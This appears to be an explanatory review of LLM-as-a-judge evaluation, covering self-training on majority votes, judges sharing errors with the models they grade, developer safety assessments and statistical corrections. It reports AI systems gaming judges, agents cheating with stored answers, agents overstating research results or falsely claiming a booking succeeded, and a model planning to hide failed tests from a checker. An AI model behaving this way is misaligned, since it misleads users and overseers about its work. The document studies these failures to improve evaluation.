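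Random changes do less harm than a model's own mistakes, but Rahman and colleagues found a similar result when they replaced the correct answers to some training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, did noticeably worse once half were wrong. In a more extreme experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all of its majority answers were wrong, and its accuracy on other competition problems still rose.

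Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3 4B by majority vote and tested it on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, nearly all of them absent from the training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66 (19.7%). Drawing new samples from the original model would have changed about 7%. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately could not produce this result, because the model trained on almost none of these problems, so it must have learned something from other problems that helped.

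### The limits of the result

Training with true labels still gave better results. On all of MATH-500, a majority vote over 64 answers was 74.7% accurate before training. After 20 steps, it was 77.2% accurate with the majority-vote reward and 84.5% with true labels. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with the majority-vote reward and 26.2 points with true labels. The majority-vote reward therefore matched most of the true-label gain in single-answer accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy, which sharpening alone would not be expected to improve.

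Doubling the batch from 256 to 512 problems did not close the gap, so errors within each batch don't seem to explain it. Small errors may instead accumulate across steps. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors at nine successive steps and found a small shared component. The average cosine similarity between errors was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for true-label updates. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had pointed in random directions.

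The study states several other limits. It trained only one model, with two runs for each reward, and Qwen models sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The runs lasted only 26 steps. After step 15, the vote-trained model's outputs rapidly became more random, and the study does not analyse this stage. The measurements also ignore how a standard training algorithm rescales updates, which can change the direction of the updates.

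The main comparison also leaves out problems on which the true-label update is zero, including those the model never gets right. For Qwen3 4B, this removed 92 of 256 problems. A vote can still push the model toward a wrong answer on these problems, and a collection with many problems beyond the model's ability would contain more such votes. When the researchers put the excluded problems back, the estimated cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, but the sideways push in the actual batch rose from 43% to 75% of the true-label update.

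### How both results can be true

The studies of collapse followed training through many more weight updates. Wilson and colleagues' full run covered about 6,700 problems, but it used large batches and updated the weights only 52 times. The DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues had covered about 6,400 problems by step 400 and had updated the weights 400 times. Training on votes may change the weights in nearly the right direction at first and still lead to collapse after hundreds of updates.

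For that to happen, the errors probably have to become more coherent during training, and the template answer shows how they could. Once a model starts giving the same answer to many unrelated questions, that answer wins the vote on many problems at once, and each win rewards the model for repeating it. The errors then all push training in the same direction, so a larger batch can't cancel them. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured error coherence throughout a run that ended in collapse. It is consistent with the steady fall in vote accuracy that Wang and colleagues observed, and with the problems on which Llama's right answers lost an early lead.

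Small batches are a less convincing explanation. Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 problems per batch, while Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared true-label direction begins to outweigh the noise at 37 to 66. But errors that stay random also cancel out over many small batches, so small batches would make training noisier without steadily pushing the model toward one answer.

The evidence on fixed labels is mixed. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were almost as accurate as votes from the current one after 20 steps, but gave only 63% of the push that true labels gave, compared with 98% for the current model's votes. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels were stable and worked about as well in the end. Both findings could be right if fixed labels slow learning but prevent the model from changing its labels to reward a bad habit.

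The effect of training repeatedly on the same problems is harder to explain. Wilson and colleagues predict that it lets errors accumulate, and Lin and colleagues found damage when they trained on small benchmarks. Yet the model that trained on 32 problems with mostly wrong votes improved on other tests. Perhaps its votes became unanimous, and so stopped affecting the weights, before they could do wider harm. Also, the damage Lin and colleagues found was mostly on the training problems, where a wrong vote has its most direct effect.

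On Wilson and colleagues' account, a larger batch would not remove an error that a model makes consistently, even if the model's votes were right on most other problems. This is the prediction most relevant to shared errors, and it has not been tested on natural mistakes. Suppose a model consistently miscounts the whole numbers in a range, as in the inequality example. It would vote for a wrong answer on every problem that involves such a count, and each vote would reward the same faulty step.

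## Reports from working systems and AI developers

A company can optimise against a judge without training a model, by having a second model repeatedly rewrite the prompt and keeping the version that scores best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops in production. In nine of the ten test sets, a model had to find problems, such as clauses that break company rules, in contracts and other legal documents. The tenth concerned code quality.

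Wahi recorded failures that came up during other work, so the report can show that a failure occurs in a working system but not how common it is. The test sets held between 9 and 100 cases, and most held fewer than 20. All the models came from one family, most figures come from a single run, and the systems are private, so nobody else can repeat the work. Wahi describes twelve kinds of failure (the paper's own count is eleven). Some were errors by the judge, but others came from the software and labels around it, and a better judge would not have fixed those.

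### When the judge was wrong

In the code loop, the judge rated collections of code from 1 to 5, and Wahi gives three cases in which it scored code far higher than a human expert did. One program kept reserving memory and never released it, which would eventually crash it. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and the expert gave it 1. An interface component that never closed its connections got 4 from the judge and 2 from the expert. A library that contained login credentials for a live system and silently discarded every error also got 4 from the judge, which praised its error handling as "defensive". The judge had identified the relevant code but misinterpreted it, so an instruction to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

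The judge made these mistakes, and nothing in the report shows that the model under test shared them. They would be shared if the code came from a model that also treats discarding errors as good practice.

The judge could also be too strict on contracts. One clause set an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal and contained a stray semicolon. The model under test flagged the term, but the judge failed the model for not flagging the semicolon.

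Without any hint, the rewriting process produced a prompt that exploited one of the judge's weaknesses. The judge favoured explanations that used certain standard terms, and the new prompt told the model to begin every explanation with them. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model got no better at finding defects. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because the change raised the score without changing what the score was supposed to measure. But at the test-set sizes Wahi gives, the two percentages can't come from the same number of cases, so part of the rise may come from a change in which explanations the judge graded.

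Wahi then tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its instructions. With the original instructions, the judge's rating matched the reference label on 46.3% of the 54 code collections. Four rounds of clearer definitions, limits on the score for known defects, and extra checking steps left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the sixth round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. This is 5.6 percentage points higher than with the original instructions, or three more matches out of 54. Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 points, measured from the fifth round, which had the lowest agreement.

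A language model also produced some of the reference labels. Senior engineers rated 15 of the 54 collections, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39. Wahi acknowledges this and calls it an example of the problem the paper describes. If that model belonged to the same family as the judge, any mistakes they shared would count as agreement.

The mixed labels also make another finding harder to interpret. A version of the judge tuned on 15 collections matched the human ratings 80% of the time, but with the same instructions it matched only 51.9% of the labels on all 54. If the 15 are the ones that people rated, the judge matched about 41% of the rest. Wahi concludes that the tuning overfitted the small sample. That is likely, but some of the drop could be because the labels on the other 39 came from a different source.

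### When the software or the labels were wrong

In one failure described in the report, the rewriting model replaced the judge's whole list of criteria with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge produced text that contained no ratings. The software that read its output treated the missing ratings as an error and filled in a 3 for each one. The average error then fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system chose the prompt without criteria as the best version so far.

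Average error can reward a judge that gives every program the same rating, because a constant guess near the middle of the scale is rarely far off. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge puts the programs in the right order, but its average error is 1. Rating every program 3 gives an average error of only 0.5, though it doesn't distinguish good programs from bad ones. So even a comparison with reference labels can be a poor proxy for the judge's quality, depending on how it is calculated. Measuring whether the judge ranked the programs correctly would have exposed the empty prompt at once.

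Wahi is inconsistent about how this was discovered, crediting a human audit alone in one passage but counting the incident in a later table among the changes that automatic checks blocked.

Faulty labels did more lasting damage. The software that converted reviewers' comments into labels recorded a contract as compliant whenever a particular marker was missing, even if the reviewer had written that the contract broke the rules. When the model correctly reported that one agreement lacked required tax clauses, the system counted this as a false alarm, and the loop then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In the training experiments, wrong labels did the most harm when they erred in the same direction, and this default errs only by labelling violations as compliant.

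Some of the agents (models that carry out tasks in steps, using software tools) also had access to stored answers. These agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases, while the same system scored 68.1% without that access. The perfect score showed that they had used the stored answers, because the expected answer to one case was a mistake that no honest analysis would produce. Wahi now plants impossible cases in test sets as an easy way to detect this kind of cheating, though they give no information about errors on ordinary cases.

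Wahi's main remedy is to give fixed rules and repeated testing priority over a model's approval. In about 50 rounds of rewriting, these rules and tests blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of the 13 had lowered the score after a reviewing model approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewing model saw only the text of each change, not its results. Wahi does not report how many good changes the model approved or rejected, so its error rate cannot be calculated from these six cases.

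The best evidence that the improved loop worked comes from the largest test set, where the score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used to rewrite the prompt and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The similar gains make it unlikely that the new prompt was merely overfitted to the 81 cases. But a model judge graded both groups, so both scores would also have risen if the rewriting had tailored the prompt to what the judge scores highly.

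### Judges that give agents too much credit

A program can often check whether an agent succeeded, for example by looking for a booking in a database. In a live system, such a check may be slow or may itself change something, so developers have a judge model read the record of the agent's actions instead. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tested such a judge against true labels, using the same small model, Qwen2.5 7B, as both agent and judge.

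The main test used 62 attempts at airline and retail customer service, of which only 10 had succeeded. The researchers compared a judge that used general instructions with one whose instructions they had revised by showing a model the judge's mistakes on other, labelled attempts.

| | General instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts passed | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Failed attempts passed | 9 of 52 | 6 of 52 |
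| **Judged success rate** | **17.7%** | **12.9%** |
| **True success rate** | **16.1%** | **16.1%** |
| Share of passed attempts that had really succeeded | 18% | 25% |

With the general instructions, the judge's estimate of the overall success rate was almost exactly right because the 9 failures it passed nearly cancelled out the 8 successes it rejected. Only 18% of the attempts it passed had succeeded, compared with 16% of all attempts, so its approval was very weak evidence of success. The revised instructions made its approvals somewhat more reliable but its estimate of the overall rate less accurate. A developer might therefore prefer one judge for measuring an agent and another for choosing good attempts.

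The revised judge reduced the number of failures passed from 9 to 6, a fall of a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as passing failures about half as often. This is weak evidence of an improvement because the two judges disagreed on only three attempts. If neither were really better, all three disagreements would favour the same judge a quarter of the time. On a second test, which involved shopping, the judges passed 23 and 22 of 47 failures. Adding labelled examples can also make a judge pass more failures. When the researchers added four to the general instructions, the judge passed 17 of the 52 customer-service failures.

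The failed attempts that the judge passed tended to end with a confident message from the agent. In one, the booking system rejected a payment because the amounts did not add up, but the agent told the customer that it had booked the flight. The judge with general instructions passed the attempt even though the rejection was in the record. It passed 7 of the 16 failed airline attempts and 2 of the 36 failed retail ones. The judge may have made these errors because it was the same model as the agent, or because a model this small is bad at reading long records. The study did not try a different judge.

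### Research agents and their reviewers

No database check can settle whether research is good, but sometimes a human result provides a standard. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a way of training AI models that worked as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

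The agents overstated their results in their write-ups. Owen and Bye could tell because the improvement can be measured. A judge that read only a write-up would have had to rely largely on the agent's claims, much as the customer-service judge relied on the agent's last message. These early results are based on a single human method, so they do not show how often agents exaggerate in general.

Other research agents have made more modest claims about their work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

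The researchers read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents even dropped attractive claims when an experiment contradicted them. Each agent could send its paper to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished document and a conference review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human authors later identified. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

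Rejecting both bad papers counts in favour of AI review, but it tests only half of what a judge has to do. In the inflation formula, two bad papers can give some idea of q, the share of bad work that a reviewer rejects, but not of p, the share of good work that it passes. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have produced the same record. They would need to include some good papers to tell the difference.

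The agents also had three outside AI review tools, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Choosing among judges can inflate a result just as choosing among answers can. If four reviewers each passed a bad paper 10% of the time, and their errors were independent, at least one would pass it 34% of the time. An author who can submit several drafts to each reviewer is even more likely to get a bad paper passed.

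The human grades also have limits, because the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. It is also hard to generalise from two papers. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the problems are less likely to be specific to one model.

Without such grades, a good review is difficult to interpret. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and produced five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop and below the standard of a main conference. According to the study, nobody had calibrated these ratings against human decisions. The papers may be close to workshop standard, or the reviewers may be lenient. Having the same reviewers read more papers would not settle which, but it would help if they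 also rated some papers that a workshop had already accepted or rejected.

### Developers that assess new models with their own

AI developers face the same difficulty when they assess a new model's safety, because no answer key lists every way it might misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released with the model in May, gives unusual detail about which models did the judging. Opus 4.7 is Opus 4.8's predecessor, and Claude Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

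| Part of the assessment | Judge | Material judged |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour during training | Opus 4.7 | Several hundred thousand records, which it summarised and rated for surprising or worrying behaviour |
| Behaviour in simulated situations | Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards | About 2,600 test sessions for each model |
| Agreement with Anthropic's written principles for Claude | Opus 4.7 | About 1,000 conversations for each model, scored on 15 qualities |
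| Accuracy of the draft safety chapter | Mythos Preview | The draft, compared with internal discussions |
| Comparison with other companies' models | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Simulated sessions based on 346 scenarios |

The practical reason for this is the number of records. The tests produced tens or hundreds of thousands, but Anthropic's staff, who spent over a hundred hours on the assessment, read only hundreds or thousands themselves. Several researchers also read the summaries of the training records and some of the records themselves.

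The judges did report faults in a related model. According to Opus 4.7's review of the training records, Opus 4.8's reasoning in about one episode in a thousand included guesses about what would please a grader, even where that differed from the task's purpose. Anthropic calls the growth of such speculation the most concerning trend in the model's training. Automated monitoring of staff use also found a rare case in which Opus 4.8 concluded that a model-based checker was wrong to reject its work, then planned to hide signs of failed tests from it. This is close to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

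Such findings show that a related judge can catch some problems, but not how many it missed. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from the same company and probably learned similar ideas of acceptable behaviour, including any mistaken ones. Anthropic reports that the two models behind the simulated sessions generally agreed, and that choosing one over the other would not have reversed any significant difference between the models under test. That is reassuring about random error, but two Claude models could also agree because they share a mistake.

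In its discussion of the written principles, Anthropic notes that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for reasons unrelated to those principles. It does not think this had much influence on Opus 4.8's high scores, and refers to a test of self-preference.

### Why a small label effect does not rule out shared errors

For that test, Anthropic collected records of an agent at work, including some in which it misled a user or gave itself extra permissions. The judges scored how safely the agent had behaved, from 0 to 10. A smaller Claude model had produced all the records, but the researchers sometimes told the judges that Claude had produced them and sometimes that another leading model had, then compared the average scores. The researchers also varied whether the judges were told that they were Claude, and whether they could reason before scoring.

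Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference in any version of the test. Opus 4.7, which had graded the new model on the written principles, showed a small but statistically significant one. The largest difference was about 0.4 points out of 10.

The test measures how the author's name changes the score. It subtracts the score under one name from the score under the other, so it cannot detect an error that the judge makes equally under both. Suppose an agent deletes a file when it should have asked first, and experts would score its conduct 4. Opus 4.7 judges the deletion reasonable and scores it 8, whether the record names Claude or another model. The measured preference is zero, but both scores are 4 points too high. If Opus 4.8 also judges such deletions reasonable, it will make them more often than a more careful model would, and Opus 4.7 will not mark it down for them.

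Favouritism toward the Claude name would have mattered little here anyway. The comparison on written principles included only Claude models, so favouritism would have raised all their scores and mostly cancelled out. An error shared by the judge and the models would still distort the comparison, because the model that makes it most often gets the most undeserved credit.

One result counts against simple favouritism. Opus 4.7 graded itself along with other models, yet Opus 4.8 had the best score, or was statistically level with the best, on all 15 qualities. A judge strongly biased toward its own behaviour would probably have ranked itself first on at least one. The result is weaker evidence about mistakes that both models share.

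A direct test for shared errors would need records that experts had already judged. Researchers could then compare how often Opus 4.7 excuses mistakes that Opus 4.8 typically makes with how often it excuses equally serious mistakes that Opus 4.8 avoids. The second group would help distinguish shared errors from general leniency, since a generally lenient judge would excuse both kinds of mistake.

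Parts of the Opus 4.8 assessment come close to having true labels because Anthropic planted the flaws itself. In one test, the model had to summarise coding work that contained known problems, such as failed tests or missing features. Opus 4.8 left out important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. In another, the model had to trace a value through deliberately misleading code. Opus 4.8 was always right, while Opus 4.7 was wrong a quarter of the time. A grader in such a test only has to check an answer against a known fact, so shared opinions about good behaviour have less room to affect the result. However, the tests are less realistic, and Anthropic describes them as simple and much shorter than the work in which the problems are most likely to appear.

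### Judges and testers from outside

The comparison with other companies' models had more varied judges. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran it with Petri, a publicly available testing tool, and averaged scores from a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model. Opus 4.8 scored as the best-behaved publicly available model on nearly every measure.

Averaging three judges' scores reduces a bias that only one judge has. If the Claude judge scored Claude models 0.6 points too favourably and the others were unbiased, the average would be 0.2 points too favourable. If all three judges made the same mistake, averaging would not reduce it, and the comparisons of many models found that leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The published chart shows the average, but each judge's separate scores would be needed to tell whether only the Claude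 judge put Opus 4.8 first.

A judge used by an outside organisation does not always make independent errors. Opus 4.7 was one of the three judges in the Petri comparison and one of the two models that conducted the test sessions. But outsiders can test different situations, which helps find problems the developer did not think of. The AI Security Institute tested whether an early version of Opus 4.8 would sabotage safety research. It found no case of the model starting sabotage unprompted. When the researchers inserted the beginning of a sabotage attempt, the model continued it 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview and 0% for Opus 4.7. The institute advises caution about these results, partly because the scenarios were limited and the model could reliably tell them from real use.

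Another company, Andon Labs, observed Opus 4.8 running a simulated shop. It found no clear cases of the worrying behaviour it had seen in other recent models, although Opus 4.8 was also easier to swindle. An advantage of this kind of simulation is that some outcomes, such as whether the shop made money, do not depend on a judge's opinion.

Mythos Preview's review of the draft safety chapter is a more limited safeguard. The model had access to many of Anthropic's internal discussions, so it could check the draft against a record of what the staff believed. It found the draft broadly accurate but pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable. A review like this can reveal known concerns that a company has left out, but not errors that the staff and their model judges all missed.

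The review also shows that one verdict can influence the next. In an earlier attempt, Mythos Preview found its own review of the Opus 4.7 report and produced something very similar. Anthropic then told it to avoid earlier reviews and start afresh. Similarly, in the essay experiments, a judge that had seen the earlier exchange gave inflated scores, while a fresh copy did not.

Outside testers may also depend on the developer in ways unrelated to model judges. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning, which helps a tester see how the model reached a result. In return for confidential information, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of its report. The approval requirement gave OpenAI a say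 in what readers would learn about its own model, though it is not evidence that OpenAI changed the findings.

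## Correcting a judge with a limited number of true labels

An evaluator who has true labels for only some answers can use them to estimate the judge's errors and adjust its scores. In the running example, the judge scored model A at 70.4% and model B at 58%, but A is right on 60% of questions and B on 70%. A few hundred labels for each model are enough to rank them correctly. Measuring the judge's errors once and reusing the result for every model takes fewer labels, but it makes the scores less accurate than leaving them unadjusted.

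### Correcting with the judge's error rates

The standard correction comes from disease screening. Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 as a way to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. In the earlier notation (b for true accuracy, p for the share of correct answers passed, q for the share of wrong answers rejected):

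Judged accuracy = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the algebra. The right-hand side equals b(p + q − 1) + (1 − q), and solving for b gives:

**True accuracy = (judged accuracy + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)**

The judge passes 93.3% of A's correct answers and rejects 64% of its wrong ones. The formula gives 0.344 / 0.573, or 60%, which is the correct value.

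To save labels, an evaluator might measure p and q on one model and reuse them for another. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right, even when the models differ in accuracy. Shared errors violate that condition. On B's answers, p is 80% and q is 93.3%. Correcting A's score with those rates gives 0.637 / 0.733, or 86.9%, which increases the error in A's score from 10 points to 27.

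Choosing the rates more carefully would not help, because correcting both models with the same p and q divides the gap between them by p + q − 1, which widens the gap and leaves their order unchanged. A's false lead of 12.4 points becomes 16.9 with B's rates and 21.6 with A's.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same effect in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points:

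| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one set of rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the shared correction lay entirely below zero, so a reader would have confidently picked the wrong winner. With separate rates, the intervals ran from about −64 to +53 points for one judge and from about −64 to +35 for the other, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to identify a winner. Both judges were close to guessing on Gemma 3's answers, where p + q − 1 was only 0.09 and 0.18, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies sampling error.

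Fiedler recommends reporting p + q − 1 for each model, and the difference between models, before trusting a shared correction. The shared correction can still be wrong when that difference is small. In mathematics, the difference was within sampling error for both judges, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, when the two models were practically level. The safe rule is to calibrate each judge separately for each model it assesses.

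When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six chatbots, separate calibration gave estimates with almost no bias. But it might have been better to use the human labels without the judge. None of the seven judges they checked on this task was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than an average of the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which was an easier task for the judge.

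### Prediction-powered inference

The error-rate correction wastes information because it uses the labels only to study the judge. If 180 of 300 labelled answers are right, that is direct evidence about the model's accuracy, and the formula ignores it. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific measurements in general, uses it. For a judge, the estimate is:

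**True accuracy ≈ judged accuracy on all answers − inflation on the labelled answers**

Suppose the judge has graded 10,000 of A's answers and passed 70.4%. An expert labels another 300, chosen at random, and the judge grades those too. In a typical sample, the judge passes 43 wrong answers and rejects 12 right ones, so it passes 31 more than the expert does. This inflates the score by 31 out of 300, or 10.3 points, and the corrected score is 60.1%.

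This removes the bias because a random sample has, on average, the same inflation as the whole set. The evaluator doesn't need to know why the judge errs, or to estimate p and q. The estimate still varies by chance, with a variance equal to that of the judge's verdicts divided by 10,000 plus that of the judge's errors divided by 300. For A, the verdicts and errors have variances of 0.208 and 0.173, so the estimate is as precise as one from 401 true labels without a judge.

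In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic add a weight, λ, that controls how far the estimate relies on the judge:

**True accuracy ≈ true accuracy on the labelled answers + λ × (judged accuracy on all answers − judged accuracy on the labelled answers)**

The term in brackets shows whether the labelled sample was unusually easy or hard. If the judge passes 73% of the labelled answers but 70.4% of all answers, the sample was probably slightly too easy, and the estimate should come down. The difference averages zero over many samples, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. Setting λ to 0 removes the judge from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the original method.

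The best λ is the covariance between verdicts and true labels, divided by the variance of the verdicts times (1 + r), where r is the ratio of labelled to judged answers. For A this is 0.1376 / (0.2084 × 1.03), or 0.64. With this λ, the 300 labels give an estimate as precise as 474 labels would give without the judge. An unlimited number of judged answers would raise that figure only to 483.

| Method, with 300 labels for A | Average estimate | 95% margin | Equivalent number of labels |
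|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 70.4% | ±0.9 points | none |
| Labels alone | 60% | ±5.5 | 300 |
| Correction with A's own error rates | 60% | ±7.3 | 174 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 60% | ±4.8 | 401 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 60% | ±4.4 | 474 |

The judge's own score has by far the narrowest margin and is the only one that is wrong.

With 300 randomly sampled labels per model, the margin of error on the difference between A and B is about 5.9 points using the judge and 7.6 without it. The true difference is 10 points, so either method would normally rank B first. If the models were only 2 points apart and the judge made errors at similar rates, reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,500 labels per model with the judge and 4,300 without.

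In Fiedler's biology test, only the weighted method picked the right winner, but it put Gemma 3's lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8. Three of the method's four intervals missed the true value. An unbiased method can miss because the labelled sample is unlucky, and an evaluator with only one sample cannot tell whether it is.

The method also requires the labels to come from a random sample of the answers under assessment. Suppose the 300 labelled answers came from an older, harder exam on which A was right only 40% of the time and the judge had the same p and q. The judge's inflation would be 18.9 points, and subtracting it from 70.4% would give 51.5%. The error-rate correction would still give 60%, which is its main advantage. It would lose this advantage if the judge's error rates changed on harder questions, as they well might.

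*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must not depend on the data used for the correction. A developer who rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 300 labels can't then use those labels to measure its errors. Answers picked by a search or produced after more training also need new labels, as in the self-training runs that were stopped in time using a small labelled set.

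### Why a judge can at best double the labels

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any such method could gain. They consider evaluators who have a random sample of true labels and any number of pass-or-fail verdicts, and who want an unbiased estimate. They prove that no method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and true labels, the judge multiplies the value of the labels by at most:

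**1 / (1 − ρ²)**

For model A, ρ² is 0.379 and the limit is 1.61. The limit is this low partly because A and the judge share errors. If their errors were independent, as in the earlier variant where A scored 50.7%, the limit would be 2.07. Although the correction can remove the inflation caused by shared errors, it cannot recover the information lost to them.

The paper's main theorem assumes that the judge's verdicts match the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so using the judge can at most double the effective number of true labels. This is why the paper's subtitle is "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data".

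The limit follows from counting the judge's rejections. The judge makes two kinds of mistake, passing wrong answers and rejecting right ones. By assumption, it makes at least as many mistakes as the model gives wrong answers. Both totals include the wrong answers the judge passed. Subtracting these leaves the right answers it rejected in the first total and the wrong answers it rejected in the second. The judge therefore rejected at least as many right answers as wrong ones, so at most half its rejections are justified.

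Let x be the share of answers that are wrong, R the share the judge rejects, s the share of rejections that are justified, and t the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Then:

ρ² = (s − x)/(1 − x) × (t − R)/(1 − R)

For a judge that does better than chance, the first fraction is never more than s, which is at most a half, and the second is never more than 1. (The requirement of at least 50% agreement covers judges that do worse than chance.)

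Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and the judge rejects all of its wrong answers and an equal number of its right ones. The judge shares none of the model's errors, and its verdicts are correct 95% of the time. But only half of the answers it rejects are wrong, and using it multiplies the value of the true labels by only 1.9.

A judge can agree closely with the true labels without giving any information about which answers are correct. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge passes 90% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts match the true labels 82% of the time and the score is not inflated.

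The theorem matters most for new models, because developers usually have to assess them with older ones. In that case, the achievable gain can be far below the theorem's limit. On questions with two possible answers, if the new model is right wherever the judge is right, the gain is at most 12.5%. If the judge is right on 80% of these questions and the model on 90%, the gain is about 1%.

The theorem does not cover model A because the judge is more accurate than A: its verdicts are right for 81.6% of A's answers, while A is right on only 60%. A more general limit is 2/ε, where the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model and ε is no greater than 1. For A, this limit is a factor of 4.3. The actual factor is 1.61, so the general limit can be very loose for a weaker model.

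Real judges did not do much better. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain on MMLU, MT-Bench and a test of common misconceptions. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little, and the gain was then slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude, the gain was larger in most of MMLU's 57 subjects than on the test as a whole, but it was below 2 in all of them.

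These tests used models from 2024, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it assesses, so it still holds if both improve. The limit may not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, because the judge may then make far fewer mistakes than the model.

### Bounding the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* looks for gains by giving up the demand for an unbiased estimate. Its method has three steps:

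1. From the labelled answers, calculate a range that contains each of the judge's two error rates with 75% probability.
2. For each possible combination of true accuracy and error rates, calculate how probable the observed labels and verdicts would be.
3. Choose the combination that makes them most probable, considering only error rates within the ranges.

For model A with 300 labels, the ranges would be about 91% to 95% for the share of correct answers the judge passes and 59% to 69% for the share of wrong answers it rejects. With fewer labels, the ranges would be wider and constrain the result less. These bounds prevent the method from fitting a chance pattern in a small sample by assigning the judge implausible error rates.

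The method introduces some bias, because one time in four a range will not contain the true rate. The researchers therefore compared methods by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Their method's error was up to about 9% lower than that of the alternatives, roughly the improvement that 10% more labels would give. When they grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and set separate bounds for each group, the reduction reached about 30%, equivalent to roughly 40% more labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

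In the main tests, the judges were much larger than the models they assessed (Llama 3.1 8B judged Qwen2.5 0.5B, for example), so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work on a model as good as its judge. The bounds must also be measured on the model being assessed. Bounds measured on B would exclude A's true rates and push the estimate toward the same error as before.

### A different judge or a panel

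Choosing a judge from another company requires no labels, but it helps only if that judge fails on different questions. In the leaderboard comparisons, two models from the same company matched on 2 to 7 percentage points more of their joint failures than two models from different companies. If changing the company reduced A's matches with its judge by 7 points, from 90% to 83%, A would score 69.3% instead of 70.4% and still be far ahead of B.

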